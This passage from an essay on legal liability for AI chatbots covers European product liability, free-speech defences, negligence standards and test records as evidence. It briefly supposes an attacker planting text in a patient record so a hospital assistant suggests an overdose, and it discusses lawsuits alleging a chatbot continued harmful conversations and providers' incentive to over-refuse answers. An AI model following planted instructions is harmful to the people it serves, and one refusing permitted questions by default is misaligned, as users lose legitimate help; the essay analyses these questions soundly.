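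Suppose a stranger plants text in a patient's record and the hospital's assistant suggests an overdose. The attack alone doesn't prove that the assistant was defective, since people can't expect software to resist every attack. But if the assistant was less secure than people were entitled to expect, the company owes the patient the full amount of her losses, even if the attacker deserves most of the blame. The company may then try to recover some of the money from the attacker.

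This protects patients because attackers are often impossible to find or have no money. Reducing the company's liability would leave the patient to bear the attacker's share, though she had even less chance than the company of stopping him. However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault helped to cause the harm. A company could therefore still make an argument like OpenAI's about Adam Raine in Europe, though a court would have to consider how teenagers predictably behave.

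Terms of service protect a company less under the Directive, because it can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. The developer of the underlying model may also be liable if the model was a defective component of the assistant, so the patient could still have someone to sue if the assistant's seller goes out of business. A company that keeps control of its software through updates can't defend itself by arguing that a flaw appeared only after the sale.

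The Directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data. An accounting firm whose assistant leaked its clients' files couldn't claim under it. According to the Directive's introduction, information isn't a product. A chatbot company will probably argue that its answers are information, so European courts may face much the same question as American ones.

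### Mushrooms and free speech

In 1988 two people ate wild mushrooms after a published guide led them to believe the mushrooms were safe. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, because product liability is meant for physical things and the threat of liability could stop people from sharing ideas.

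FIRE, an American free-speech group, thinks the same reasoning protects much of what chatbots write. It also cites a lawsuit by a mother who blamed her son's suicide on the game Dungeons & Dragons. The courts dismissed the suit because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas, not the physical product. FIRE argues that if a chatbot's only fault is that it said something wrong, compensation would punish speech.

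FIRE's practical worry is over-restriction. A newspaper can check each sentence before it prints it, but an AI developer can't, so it may close off whole subjects instead. Some numbers show how this could happen. Suppose an answer about household chemicals earns the provider one cent and is worth $5 to the person who asked. One such answer in a million leads to an injury for which the provider pays $50,000. The expected cost of answering is

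$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$50{,}000 = \$0.05$$

The provider loses four cents on every answer, so it has a reason to refuse, even though refusing costs people $5 of value for each five cents of harm it avoids.

This objection is strong against making providers pay for every harm connected with an answer, but weaker against the design-defect test that weighs danger against benefit. A court that applies that test properly would count the $5. FIRE could answer that even unsuccessful lawsuits are expensive, so providers may still refuse to answer. But with no liability, the provider earns its cent from every answer, including dangerous ones, and someone else pays for the injuries.

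The main reply to the free-speech objection is that many of the claims concern conduct. The Raines object to the content of ChatGPT's answers, but also to a system that allegedly flagged hundreds of messages and still continued the conversation. The publisher of a mushroom guide, by contrast, doesn't know who is reading it and can't intervene when a reader is in danger.

*Winter* also leaves some room for claims about software. The court contrasted the mushroom guide with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might be like the charts. A dosing assistant looks a lot like a chart, while a chatbot that discusses philosophy looks more like a book. ChatGPT can be used for both purposes. FIRE accepts that the same AI system can act as a search engine, a companion or an agent,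 and that the First Amendment may not apply to each use in the same way.

In Garcia's case, Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The judge let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) slightly overstates the ruling by describing the judge as having rejected the argument. The question has since come up in the Florida State litigation, where a widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI.

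### How careful is careful enough?

Another objection is that nobody knows what standard a provider has to meet. Determined experts can get past nearly every safeguard, so treating each bypass as proof of negligence would make every provider negligent.

Negligence law doesn't require perfect protection. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for it in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is required if its burden $B$ is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

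$$B < P \times L$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the harm and $L$ is the size of the loss. For a safeguard that only sometimes works, $P$ is the amount by which the safeguard lowers that probability.

Suppose better monitoring would cut successful break-ins from ten a year to four, and each break-in costs its victims $1 million. The monitoring would prevent $6 million of losses a year. A provider that refuses to spend $2 million a year on it is careless by this standard, even though four break-ins would still happen with it. If the monitoring costs $8 million a year, including losses to honest users, the provider can reasonably do without it.

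The formula makes a standard possible even when safeguards can be beaten. But it doesn't supply the numbers, and juries in different states could reach very different ones, especially since the rate of attacks is hard to predict. A provider might meet the standard in one court and fail it in another with the same product.

Legislation could make this more predictable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a federal law requiring chatbot companies to prevent reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test for them, and publish the results. The advocacy group notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that its technology may continue to be used under licence. Relying on lawsuits alone is risky because a bankrupt company may have little left to pay victims, and a new owner may not inherit the debts. But "reasonably foreseeable"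 is no more precise in a statute than in court, so a law would add most if it specified which tests a company must run.

### Test records as evidence

A company's own tests are among the best evidence of what it could foresee. If a red team got the hospital's assistant to justify a harmful dose in March, the company would struggle to argue in June that such misuse was unforeseeable. The Raines use OpenAI's records this way, citing its moderation flags and its acknowledgement that safeguards can weaken over long conversations.

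This can discourage testing. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane) argues that people can't instinctively predict how an AI system will go wrong, and that the developers who could find out have the least incentive to do so. A developer that looks hard for problems creates documents that a plaintiff's lawyer can read to a jury, while one that barely looks can say more convincingly that the harm was a surprise.

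Rane would shift the incentives by judging each party on how responsibly it acted on what it knew about the system. Courts would start from presumptions against the developer, for example that AI is less predictable than people. The developer could rebut them by publishing its test results and letting independent testers examine the model across the ways people actually use it. This is a sensible way to make testing help developers in court, though a small company may struggle to pay for the tests.

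Existing law already gives companies some reason to find and fix flaws. A company that finds a flaw is usually better off fixing it, because American courts often bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove earlier negligence, and a record that the company knew and waited is much more damaging. Under the failure-to-warn claim in Raine, ignorance is also a weak defense if the danger was "knowable".

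The new European rules go further by letting a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. In countries that allow the defence, a company can still argue that no one could have discovered the flaw when it released the product. But courts judge this by the general state of scientific and technical knowledge, not by what the company's staff knew. Once researchers have published a type of attack, a company that never tested for it will find it hard to claim that the attack was undiscoverable.
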